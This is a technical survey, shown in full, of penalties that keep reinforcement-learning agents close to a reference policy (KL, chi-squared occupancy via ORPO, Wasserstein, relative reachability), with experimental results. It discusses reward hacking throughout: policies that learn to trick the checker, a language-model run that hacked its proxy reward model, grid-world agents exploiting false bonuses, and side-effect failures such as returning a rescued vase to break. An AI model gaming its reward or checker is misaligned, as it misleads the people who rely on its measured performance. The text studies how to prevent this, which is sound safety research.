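B is the range of the reward and H is the number of tokens. If B = 1, H = 1,000 and the KL is 0.0001 nats per token, the average reward can change by at most 0.22. The paper cautions that KL on the current task's inputs protects old abilities only if the new data are close enough to the old.

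In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether KL on the new task predicts the loss of old abilities. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, then measured performance on unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, left old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning to similar new-task performance weakened them much more.

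To look for the cause, they used a small image classifier that they could train to convergence. When shown a handwritten digit, it could answer with any digit of the same parity, so many different policies had perfect accuracy. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. The table shows the fraction of the variation in forgetting that each measure explained.

| Measure of change, on the new task unless noted | Variation explained (R²) |
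|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in the network's weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

A further test suggests that the link between KL and forgetting is more than a correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfectly accurate labeling was closest to the original model and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

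In the language models, forward KL explained 71 percent of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noisy estimates. They also say they don't know why a change on one task disrupts others, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models. An RLHF Book lecture quotes the 0.96 figure without mentioning that it comes from the small classifier.

The result is weaker evidence about safety than it looks from the scores, because these are averages on ordinary tests and are a poor guide to rare disasters. Forward KL is also the direction that mostly measures dropped behavior, so it is a natural choice for predicting lost skills but is poor at detecting a newly added hack.

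An explicit KL penalty may not add much protection for old abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters with a penalty weight of 0.05 and without the penalty. The trade-off between gains in new abilities and losses in old ones was similar, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. The tests of old abilities included two safety datasets. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training the model on its own samples.

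Shenfeld and colleagues support this with a theorem. When the reward is either success or failure, an idealized form of reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. If the policy can represent any distribution, the result is the starting model with its failures filtered out. But success can include tricking the checker. If the starting model solves a task honestly 10 percent of the time and tricks the checker 0.001 percent of the time, tricks make up about 0.01 percent of its answers after filtering. On a harder task, with honest solutions at 0.01 percent and tricks at 0.1 percent, they make up 91 percent. The successful policy closest to the starting model then cheats nearly all the time, because the starting model usually succeeds by cheating.

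Developers of tool-using agents are increasingly dropping the KL penalty toward a fixed reference. According to the RLHF Book lecture, the 2026 training recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 include no such penalty. They instead skip updates on tokens whose probabilities have moved too far from those of the policy that generated the data, which doesn't limit the total drift over many updates. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and his coauthors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. Without a limit on the distance from a trusted reference, the data-processing inequality can't limit how much the outcomes differ, so confidence in these agents' outcomes has to come from other evidence.

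### When closeness in actions is enough

A limit on how far the agent's trajectory probabilities can differ from the reference's requires no assumption about how the environment responds to errors. But the environment must stay the same, the difference must be measured on inputs the agent will encounter, and the limit must be small enough for the stakes and the number of copies of the agent.

When the designer knows only how well the agent matches single actions in the demonstrator's states, more has to be true. Simchowitz and colleagues give two bounds:

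- extra cost ≤ B × expected number of steps with a different action
- extra cost ≤ L × total size of the action errors.

B is the largest future cost possible from any point. L is the most the future cost can change per unit change in one action.

The first bound suits discrete choices. For the valve clone, it gives the same limit of 1 as in the previous section, because the clone makes 0.01 wrong moves per episode, each with a cost of up to 100. An automatic shutoff that ended any flood after five steps would reduce the maximum cost of a wrong move to 5. If the agent then returned to normal operation, the extra cost would be about 0.05, with no change in how closely the agent imitates the demonstrator.

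The second bound suits motor commands, but it is useful only when L is small. In the unstable system x' = 1.1x + u, an error of 1 in the first of 100 replayed actions moves the final state by about 12,500. If the learned policy keeps the system stable, so that a disturbance is at most Cρ^t times its original size after t steps, and the policy's action changes by at most S per unit change in the state, then L is at most C(2 + S)/(1 − ρ). With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and S = 1, L is at most 30, so action errors that total 0.01 add at most 0.3 to the cost.

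B and L describe what happens when the learned policy stays in control after a mistake. Either can be large even when the reference is safe and stable. In the hard example, the demonstrators were stable, but their imitators still drifted exponentially. The designer has to check which states the learned policy reaches, and can't do that from a log of the demonstrator's states.

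## Comparing the states an agent visits

A designer can run an agent and compare the states it visits with those the reference visits. In the valve example, the site is either dry or flooded. Under the learned policy, the probability that it is still dry at the start of step t is 0.99^(t − 1), which averages 63.4 percent over the 100 steps. The site is therefore flooded 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent under the reference. The total variation between the two state occupancies is 0.36, although the total variation between the actions at each step is only 0.0099.

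This larger number, the total variation between the two policies' state occupancies, is the most their average rewards can differ when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the state. With a reward of 1 for every dry step, the operator's average reward falls by exactly 0.36.

For reverse KL, the chain rule shows what a comparison of actions omits:

KL(state-action occupancy) = KL(state occupancy) + average KL between actions

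The average is over the states that the learned policy visits. For the valve operator, the state term is 1.29 nats and the action term is 0.04, for a total of 1.33. A penalty on the average action KL therefore covers less than 3 percent of the change in occupancy. The operator would also meet a limit of 1 on the chi-squared divergence between actions in each state, with a value of 0.98, whereas the same limit on state occupancy would cap the flooded share at 7.5 percent.

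### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

The action ratio learned/reference is easy to calculate when the designer has both policies. The occupancy ratio also depends on how the environment responds to long sequences of actions, which nobody can usually write down as a formula. Designers estimate it from samples instead. They run both policies, collect the state-action pairs, and train a neural network called a discriminator to tell which policy each pair came from. Its output for a pair is a number d(s, a), and training minimizes

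average of log(1 + exp(−d)) over the learned policy's pairs + average of log(1 + exp(d)) over the reference's pairs.

For each pair, this sum is lowest when exp(d) equals the learned occupancy divided by the reference occupancy. A well-trained discriminator therefore outputs the logarithm of this ratio. In the valve example, flooded states are 74 times as common under the learned policy, so the best output for a flooded state is log 74, or about 4.3.

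The method needs only samples from the reference, so a log of a person's behavior can be enough. But the log may contain too few rare events. The valve reference floods the site in 1 percent of episodes, so a log of 50 episodes has about a 61 percent chance of containing no flood. If the log contains no flood, the discriminator can separate flooded states perfectly, and nothing in the data limits how large its output grows.

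Ho and Ermon made this approach well known in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL, 2016). They train the discriminator and the policy in turn, and reward the policy for visiting pairs that the discriminator misclassifies as the demonstrator's. When the discriminator can do no better than chance, the two occupancies match. Behavior cloning, by contrast, matches only the demonstrator's actions in states the demonstrator visited.

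In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) compared behavior cloning with methods like GAIL on simulated robots. They concluded that the GAIL-like methods perform better mainly because they match the demonstrator's states. They also taught a simulated arm to push objects by specifying a distribution of states by hand, with no reward function or demonstrations. These experiments test imitation without a flawed reward pulling the agent away from the reference, so they don't show that matching states prevents reward hacking.

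### A guarantee for correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues provide the main argument that it does. Their definition of a good proxy, which the first section introduced, can be made exact. Standardize each reward by subtracting its average under the reference and dividing by its standard deviation there, and call the results z_proxy and z_true. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is

r = average of z_proxy × z_true over the reference's state-action occupancy,

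and the proxy is good if r is positive. The guarantee then takes three steps.

1. Let e = z_proxy − r × z_true, which is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference, e has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r².
2. Under the learned policy, the average of e is the sum of (learned occupancy − reference occupancy) × e over all pairs. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this sum to √((1 − r²) × χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancies.
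3. The same average equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, where each gain is the improvement over the reference in standard deviations. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]/r.

Suppose r = 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 with the same proxy gain, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the agent may be doing worse than the reference. If the learned policy visits any pair that the reference never visits, χ² is infinite and there is no lower bound on the true gain.

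The bound suggests maximizing

proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = (standard deviation of the proxy under the reference) × √(1 − r²).

A better proxy needs a smaller penalty, but improvement is not guaranteed. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy beats the reference on both rewards but the guaranteed gain never rises above zero, and another where maximizing the guaranteed gain finds the best policy.

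The correlation is hard to estimate when disasters are rare. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary operation and the proxy tracks it perfectly, but the proxy omits a disaster that occurs on one in a million of the reference's steps and lowers the true reward by 10,000. The disaster adds about 100 to the variance of the true reward, so the real correlation is only about 0.1. A designer who had people score 1,000 ordinary steps would almost certainly see no disaster and would estimate a correlation of 1, and the formula would then give a penalty of zero.

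### Why an average over actions can't give the same guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on the average distance between actions has no comparable guarantee. The result covers reverse KL, chi-squared and total variation, with any penalty weight and any increasing function of the average. For each such penalty and each r below 1, some environment has a policy that beats the reference on the penalized objective but does worse on the true reward.

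The construction resembles the valve. A good state has a one-way exit to a bad state, and the proxy swaps their values. The proxy still correlates with the true reward because it is right about two other states. At each step in the good state, the reference leaves with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, and the learned policy leaves with probability 2(1 − γ), or 1 and 2 percent when γ = 0.99. This difference raises the bad state's share of the discounted time in the two states from one half to about two-thirds. As γ approaches 1, the average distance between actions shrinks toward zero, but the shift toward the bad state stays about the same. The proxy gain therefore eventually exceeds any penalty fixed in advance.

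This is consistent with the earlier result that a limit on trajectory KL limits the change in outcomes. In an episode that starts in the good state, the total KL stays near 0.19 nats however close γ is to 1, because the agent spends more steps in that state as the KL per step falls. The average goes to zero only because it divides this total by an ever longer horizon. In any one environment, changing from an average to a total only rescales the penalty weight, so the theorem doesn't show whether a tuned action penalty would work in that environment.

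### The ORPO algorithm

To apply the occupancy penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues developed Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO. Each round has five steps.

1. Run the learned policy and the reference for the same number of episodes.
2. Train the discriminator to distinguish their state-action pairs.
3. Estimate χ² as the average of exp(d) − 1 over the learned policy's pairs.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) × (exp(d) − 1) from the proxy reward of each pair.
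5. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with a standard algorithm, PPO.

For a KL penalty, step 4 subtracts λ × d instead. Since d is a logarithm, this puts a far smaller penalty on states that the reference rarely visits (see the section on rare outcomes).

The exponential makes the algorithm numerically unstable, so Laidlaw and colleagues limit the penalty on any one pair and discard the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end when they estimate χ². Without the limit on the penalty, numerical errors stopped training. Making this limit ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the results. But the theory assumes the protection of an unlimited penalty on states that the reference never visits, and the algorithm can't impose one with this limit in place.

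### Results in five environments

The experiments tested penalties on actions, states and state-action pairs. In the traffic simulator, the reference was a clone of a standard model of human driving. In a pandemic simulator, the agent set the level of lockdown, and the proxy omitted the political cost. In glucose control, the agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of health. In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes, but one square made all of them look watered and so gave a high proxy reward. In the fifth test, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model was trained with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy, and a much larger reward model served as the true reward.

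The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher rewards are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
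| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action pairs, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action pairs, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| *Reference policy* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| *Trained on the true reward* | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The clearest evidence for comparing occupancy comes from glucose control. No action penalty beat the reference at any weight, while both state-action penalties did nearly as well as training on the true reward. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the small shortfalls add up and the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. An occupancy penalty measures that change in glucose directly.

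The other results are more mixed. In traffic, action penalties removed most of the damage and did much better than the reference. The state-only chi-squared penalty barely beat the reference, and results with the state-only KL penalty varied so much that at least one run must still have hacked the reward. In the pandemic simulator, KL on states gave the best result, so chi-squared isn't always better, but every method did far worse than an agent trained on the true reward. In the tomato world, the chi-squared occupancy penalties beat training on the true reward, which suggests that staying near the reference also made learning easier.

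For the language model, Laidlaw and colleagues treated a whole response as one action, so comparing actions is the same as comparing occupancy. The experiment therefore compares only chi-squared with KL, and the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. When another language model judged the answers, the median win rate against the reference was 52.8 percent for chi-squared training and 51.5 percent for KL. The worst runs differed far more, with 52.0 percent for chi-squared and 11.9 percent for KL, where one of the five runs had hacked the reward.

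#### How sensitive the results are to the weight

The table shows each method at its best weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues found using the true reward. A designer who needs a proxy can't choose the weight this way. In traffic, the state-action chi-squared penalty scored −54.35 with a weight of 0.00001 and −1.15 with a weight four times as large. At the weight in between, the median score was −1.35, but the standard deviation across runs was 30.

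A very large weight isn't safe in practice either. The proxy gain in standard deviations can never exceed √χ², so when λ equals the proxy's standard deviation, no policy can beat the reference on the penalized objective. Training for glucose control started from the reference, so at that weight no move away from it could have improved the exact objective. But the trained policy scored −113.3, much worse than the reference's −72.6, so the error must come from the discriminator or the training process.

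### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu and colleagues address both the choice of proxy and the quality of the discriminator. They train the policy against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. In the units used above, their guarantee is

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

The subtraction under the second square root makes this bound tighter. Part of the change in occupancy produced the proxy gain, and the correlation already determines how that part affects the true reward. The subtraction removes that part, leaving only the change that can do unexpected harm. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, nothing remains after the subtraction, and the guaranteed true gain is 0.8 instead of 0.5. With χ² = 4, most of the change remains, and the guarantee is −0.24, hardly better than −0.25.

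Among state-action pairs with the same proxy reward, the worst-case true reward is lowest for those the learned policy visits much more often than the reference policy does. To do well under this reward, an agent has to earn its proxy reward without concentrating on pairs the reference policy seldom visits.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that their discriminator matched the exact ratio well in glucose control. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with ORPO elsewhere still visited pairs that the reference never visited. ORPO gives the discriminator only a few updates per round, and training it more thoroughly, with no other change to ORPO, greatly reduced those visits and improved the worst-case reward. Liu and colleagues' own method had the best worst-case reward and remained competitive on the true reward. They also scored the traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 sampled reward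 functions at each of several correlations, and their method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

The results are limited as evidence about disasters, because Liu and colleagues excluded trajectories from the reward figures when a policy visited pairs outside the reference's experience. They reported the share of such visits separately, but their theory sets no limit on the damage those visits can do. Their bound on the discriminator's error also averages over the reference's occupancy, so the error could still be large where the reference rarely goes. The error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it can take 16 times as much data. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator flagged no unvisited pairs, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed rare events.

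The new method also needs a value for r. The researchers chose the value whose policy had the best worst-case reward, which avoids using the true reward. But each r defines a different set of possible true rewards, and they acknowledge that it isn't clear which worst case is meaningful. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commute time. A designer can see from its weights which features the policy is most likely to exploit, but the variant's advantage declined when the test used features that weren't in training.

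### When no penalty weight works

An occupancy penalty can also fail because the policy designers want is itself far from the reference. Suppose the good policy improves the proxy by 2 at a distance of 1 from the reference, while a hack improves it by 10 at a distance of 3. The good policy scores higher than the reference only if the penalty weight λ is below 2, and higher than the hack only if 2 − λ is greater than 10 − 3λ, which requires λ to be above 4. At every weight, therefore, either the reference or the hack scores higher than the good policy.

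Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, trained a safe reference, a hacking policy and a good policy with access to the true reward in four grid worlds. In Box Moving, for example, the agent should push a box upward, but a button gives a false bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly by pushing the box down. They then calculated whether any weight λ ranked the good policy above the other two. The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which such a weight existed. "Soft" policies choose each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its estimated value, and "near-greedy" policies take the best action except for the 5 percent of the time when they choose at random.

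| Policies and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, root chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, root chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The tomato result probably differs from ORPO's success in a similar world because the two studies used different reference policies. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then added 10 percent random actions, so the good policy was close to the reference. Opryshko and colleagues trained theirs for a limited time in a version of the world without the hack.

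The test is narrower than a trial of ORPO because it ranks three fixed policies and doesn't train any with the penalty. Some intermediate policy might improve on the reference and still rank above the hack. In theory, a large weight on the penalty would also keep the agent at the reference's level, which may be enough for a cautious designer. The test does show that comparing states doesn't remove the trade-off, described earlier for rare actions, between blocking disasters and blocking improvements.

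Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the agent's experiences instead of limiting distance. Before learning from a new experience, the agent predicts how its policy would develop with and without it, and discards the experience if its current estimate of value favors the policy that develops without it. This matched training on the true reward in their tests, but it requires initial data free of hacking. In the tomato world, it also needed a model of the environment that wasn't fooled by the trick.

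### What a share of time leaves out

Occupancy measures how much time the agent spends in each state, but not when or in which episodes. If the site is flooded 10 percent of the time, every episode could end with a short flood, or one episode in ten could be flooded from start to finish, and the state occupancy would be the same. The two cases are equally bad if harm is proportional to time under water, but if any flood is a disaster, the first case has ten times as many disasters.

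The order of actions can also matter. Suppose the reference backs up a database and then deletes the old copy, while the agent deletes the old copy first and then tries to make the backup. If the state records only which command is running, both spend the same share of time on each command, and the comparison misses the difference. To detect it, the state must also record whether a backup exists.

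Averaging over an agent's time gives little weight to brief disasters. Suppose that once in every 10,000-step episode, an agent issues a command that destroys a database. The command takes up 0.01 percent of the agent's time. If the reference issues it in one episode in a thousand, the chi-squared divergence for this command is about 0.1 and the reverse KL is about 0.0006 nats. Comparing whole trajectories instead gives log(1,000), or 6.9 nats. The designer can partly fix this by adding "the database is gone" to the state, so that the loss counts at every remaining step.

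### When the state is the whole text

For a language model, the state is usually all the text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the probability of reaching it is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The occupancy ratio is then the product of the token ratios. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL between occupancies equals the discounted sum of the per-token KLs, apart from a constant factor that comes from how they define the average. With a discount factor near 1, comparing occupancies is almost the same as comparing whole trajectories.

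For text, comparing occupancy therefore loses its main advantage, which is that it treats different routes to the same state as the same. When the agent in the earlier example writes "shut" where the reference writes "closed", every later state includes that difference, so the agent is about as far from the reference as under a trajectory comparison. Comparing how often the site is dry or flooded would ignore the wording.

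Laidlaw and colleagues expect comparisons of actions and comparisons of occupancy to give different results once language models act over many turns or use tools. Comparing occupancy in these settings requires a definition of state that groups many texts together, for example by the files on a computer or the balance of an account. Grouping can reduce the distance between two policies but never increase it, by the same inequality that applies to outcomes. It is useful for removing differences in wording, but careless grouping can also remove important differences, such as whether a site is dry or flooded. For a physical site, readings from a few sensors may be enough to define the state. For an agent with access to email and a command line, the designer has to decide in advance which of its effects on the world to record.

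## Wasserstein distances and the choice of what counts as similar

Suppose the valve operator can also wave at a camera, and the reference opens the valve and waves with probability 0.0001 each per step. One agent raises only the probability of opening the valve, to 0.01, and another raises only the probability of waving, also to 0.01. For both agents, the reverse KL is 0.036 nats per step and the chi-squared divergence is 0.98. Every measure built from probability ratios gives the two agents the same distance, because swapping the labels "open the valve" and "wave" turns one agent into the other and leaves the reference unchanged.

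A Wasserstein distance can distinguish the two agents because it also depends on the ground cost, which the designer chooses to define how far apart two outcomes are.

### Moving probability

Picture the learned distribution as piles of earth and the reference distribution as holes of the same total size. A transport plan specifies how much earth goes from each pile x to each hole y, and each unit costs c(x, y) to move. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that fills every hole:

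W(learned, reference) = the minimum over plans of the sum of (probability moved from x to y) × c(x, y)

If c behaves like an ordinary distance, meaning that it is symmetric and a detour is never shorter than the direct route, there is an equivalent dual form:

W(learned, reference) = the maximum over h of (average of h under learned − average of h under reference),

where h can be any function that differs by at most c(x, y) between any two outcomes x and y. Half of this is easy to see. Moving some probability from x to y changes the average of h by at most that probability times c(x, y), so no such h can change by more than the cost of the cheapest plan.

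The dual form guarantees that if harm changes by at most L per unit of ground cost, average harm can rise by at most L × W. The designer doesn't need to know the harm function, only that it varies this smoothly.

The Wasserstein distance also stays finite where KL doesn't. The two controllers in an earlier section, whose commands always differed by 0.01, had an infinite KL in both directions, but the Wasserstein distance between their commands is 0.01 when the ground cost is the numerical difference. An unstable system can still magnify that difference, so a guarantee about states requires measuring the distance between states.

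### The ground cost decides the verdict

In the valve example, the site is flooded 36.6 percent of the time under the learned policy and 0.5 percent under the reference. The optimal transport plan moves the difference in probability, 0.361, between "flooded" and "dry".

| Ground cost between dry and flooded | Wasserstein distance between state occupancies |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0036 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
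| 1,000 | 361 |

With a limit of 1, the operator passes in the first two rows and fails in the third, although its behavior is the same in all three. If every pair of different states is 1 apart, as in the middle row, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance.

With only two states, a larger ground cost has the same effect as a larger penalty weight. Relative costs matter when agents can differ in more ways. Suppose another agent keeps the site dry but leaves a lamp on for an extra 36.1 percent of the time. If the designer sets the cost between "lamp on" and "lamp off" to 0.01 and the cost between "flooded" and "dry" to 1,000, this agent has a distance of 0.0036 and the operator has a distance of 361. If the designer swaps the two costs, the distances swap too, and leaving the lamp on is penalized far more than flooding the site.

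### Rare disasters are cheap

A disaster adds to the Wasserstein distance only its probability times its distance from the reference behavior. For example, an agent that is always 1 unit from the reference in some harmless respect has a Wasserstein distance of 1. So does an agent that matches the reference except that it causes a disaster 1,000 units away once in a thousand episodes.

Let q be the disaster's probability under the reference, and suppose every ordinary outcome is at least D away from it. Any probability of disaster above q has to travel at least D, so

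p ≤ q + W/D.

With W = 0.01 and D = 1, the agent can cause a one-in-a-million disaster about 1 percent of the time, the same cap as for total variation. Holding the added probability to one in a million requires D = 10,000. The second term doesn't depend on q, so the protection has to come from a large D. The designer can set D high only for disasters they have thought of, or that some general rule places far away.

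### Imitating demonstrators

In *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to minimize a Wasserstein distance from demonstrations. The optimal transport plan depends on the whole episode, so an agent can't compute it while still acting. Their method therefore matches each state-action pair, as it occurs, to the nearest demonstrated pairs that haven't already been fully matched. A closer match earns a higher reward for that step. The total distance under this greedy plan is an upper bound on the true Wasserstein distance and can exceed it (7 instead of 5 in their illustration). The method needs no discriminator, unlike the estimates in the previous section.

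The ground cost was the straight-line distance between state-action pairs, with each measurement divided by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. Across six tasks, the method did better than a GAIL-like competitor on four, equally well on one and worse on one. It also taught a simulated humanoid to run using a single demonstration, which Dadashi and colleagues say had not been done before.

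Two of their variations bear on the choice of cost. In one, they skipped the division by standard deviation, and performance dropped significantly on every task but one, even though this changed only the units in the ground cost. In the other, they let any number of steps match the same demonstrated pair, so the agent only had to stay near something the demonstrator had done, without doing it equally often. Performance dropped significantly on three tasks.

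In a door-opening task, the only data was video of 25 human demonstrations, and there was no obvious ground cost. A network learned to give similar representations to frames that showed the same stage of the task in different videos, and the distance between representations served as the ground cost. The agent learned to open the door consistently.

*Co-Imitation* (Rajani, Arndt and colleagues, 2022) makes the designer's choice more explicit. To get a simulated humanoid to copy the movements of people with differently shaped bodies, it maps both bodies to a shared set of features and compares their states there, in one version using a Wasserstein distance. Differences that the features leave out don't affect the comparison, which is fine for copying a gait but a real risk if the features omit a bystander.

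These experiments show that the Wasserstein distance works for imitation when the ground cost suits the task. None of them included a flawed reward that encouraged the agent to depart from the demonstrator's behavior.

### A Wasserstein penalty for language models

Na, Na and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual KL penalty with a Wasserstein one in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*. In their example, a model has to name a small cat in a picture. If the reference puts nearly all its probability on "cat", a model that favors "kitten" is as far from it under the Jensen-Shannon divergence as one that favors "table". KL also treats both as complete mismatches.

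Their ground cost is the distance between token embeddings, the lists of numbers the reference model uses to represent tokens. At each position in the answer, they measure the distance between the two models' next-token distributions, then add up these distances.

An exact calculation over a whole vocabulary would be too slow, so they make three approximations:

- They add a term that favors spread-out transport plans. This turns the problem into a quick series of rescalings known as the Sinkhorn algorithm.
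- They keep the costs only between each token and its 512 nearest neighbors, and treat all other pairs as infinitely far apart.
- At each position they keep the 128 most likely tokens from each model, plus the token that the model actually produced. Everything else goes into one dummy entry.

The algorithm computes a number φ for each token, and training subtracts β × φ from the reward. The printed algorithm recovers φ with a minus sign that contradicts the paper's derivation, so anyone reimplementing it should check the sign of the penalty. Training took 2.5 percent longer than with KL, and peak memory rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

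They tested the penalty on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and holding a dialogue. For each distance, they searched for the best penalty weight. GPT-4o then compared the answers on 50 prompts, and they repeated the comparison five times. The table shows each model's win rate in percent.

| Penalty | Summaries: against reference | Summaries: against reverse KL | Dialogue: against reference | Dialogue: against reverse KL |
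|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | – | 82.8 | – |
| Forward KL | 31.6 | 4.0 | 80.8 | 56.4 |
| Total variation | 36.4 | 5.2 | 74.8 | 37.6 |
| Chi-squared | 90.4 | 54.0 | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| Wasserstein | 92.4 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 61.6 |

The comparison with reverse KL is the most trustworthy part. Na and colleagues write every penalty as a term subtracted from the reward, and PPO treats rewards as fixed numbers when computing an update. This gives the right update for reverse KL and the Wasserstein penalty, but not for the others. For forward KL, the term is −log(z)/z, where z is the token's learned probability divided by its reference probability. If the learned probability has fallen to half the reference probability, the term is a penalty of about 1.4, which lowers the probability further, whereas a true forward-KL penalty would raise it. If the code works as the paper describes, this error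 may explain the terrible summaries under forward KL, although Na and colleagues attribute them to exploding ratios. In dialogue, where forward KL did much better, its chosen weight was 0.0001, the smallest in the search.

The advantage over reverse KL was smaller elsewhere. The Wasserstein model won 53.2 percent of comparisons with a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model and 56.0 percent with a Qwen model. The Wasserstein model solved 8.8 percent of programming problems on the first attempt, against 8.3 percent for reverse KL. The result also depends on the approximation. Reducing the number of Sinkhorn steps from 10 to 5 cut the win rate on summaries from 60.8 to 32.8 percent.

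This is reasonable evidence that the penalty produces somewhat better answers. It is hardly evidence about safety, because the judge assessed the quality of the summaries and the helpfulness of the dialogue, and the experiments didn't measure reward hacking or rare harmful answers.

### Is nearness in an embedding nearness in consequences?

With a good embedding, the Wasserstein distance is small for many substitutions that barely change the meaning. In an earlier example, an agent used up much of its KL budget by writing "shut" where the reference writes "closed", but this change adds almost nothing to the Wasserstein distance. Na and colleagues show a similar case, in which their model preferred a close variant of the reference's word and received a large KL penalty but a small Wasserstein one.

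But a language model learns its embeddings by predicting text, which tends to put words that occur in similar contexts near each other. "Open" and "close" occur in very similar contexts, as do "enable" and "disable", and the names of the test database and the live one. A fixed embedding also gives a pair of words the same distance in every context, whether the agent is writing a story about a kitten or typing the name of a file to delete.

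Their measurements suggest that neither the Wasserstein penalty nor KL is a good guide to whether whole answers mean the same thing. They compared the penalties with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. On summaries, the correlation with similarity was 0.22 for the Wasserstein penalty and 0.17 for KL. On dialogue, it was 0.17 for the Wasserstein penalty and 0.02 for KL. In training on summaries, the two penalties usually moved together, with a correlation of 0.92. Using embeddings from the larger Gemma model for the smaller one cut the win rate against reverse KL from 60.8 to 55.6 percent.

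Adding up Wasserstein distances between actions has a deeper problem, which is that the total doesn't limit how much outcomes change. The environment can turn nearby actions into distant results. With KL, the chain rule turns the per-step values into a limit on the KL between trajectories, which in turn limits the change in outcomes. Suppose the embedding puts "open" 0.01 from "wait", and the agent always opens the valve where the reference always waits. The Wasserstein total over 100 steps is 1, and every episode ends in a flood. An agent that uses a harmless synonym at distance 0.01 in every step has the same total. KL would be infinite for both agents, so it would flag the first but couldn't distinguish it from the second.

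A designer who cares about consequences therefore needs a ground cost between states of the world.

### Relative reachability

Researchers who study side effects have worked on this problem without Wasserstein distances. They score how far the world has moved from a baseline state, usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base the score on what remains possible. Let R(x; s) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is

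the average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

The agent can reach both "dry" and "flooded" from a dry site, but only "flooded" from a flooded one, so flooding the site has a penalty of 0.5 if the baseline is dry. Waving has a penalty of 0 because the agent can lower its arm again. Using this penalty as the ground cost from the reference's states to the learned policy's would give the valve operator a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 × 0.361, or about 0.18, and the waving agent a distance of 0.

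Averaging over states makes the penalty increase with the amount of damage. A simpler penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline reaches its maximum when the agent breaks one vase, so an agent that has broken one vase out of a hundred has no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

The choice of baseline causes most of the known failures.

- *The starting state.* A sushi dish travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Eating it is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.
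- *What would have happened if the agent had never acted.* An agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward, the agent puts it back on the belt to break.
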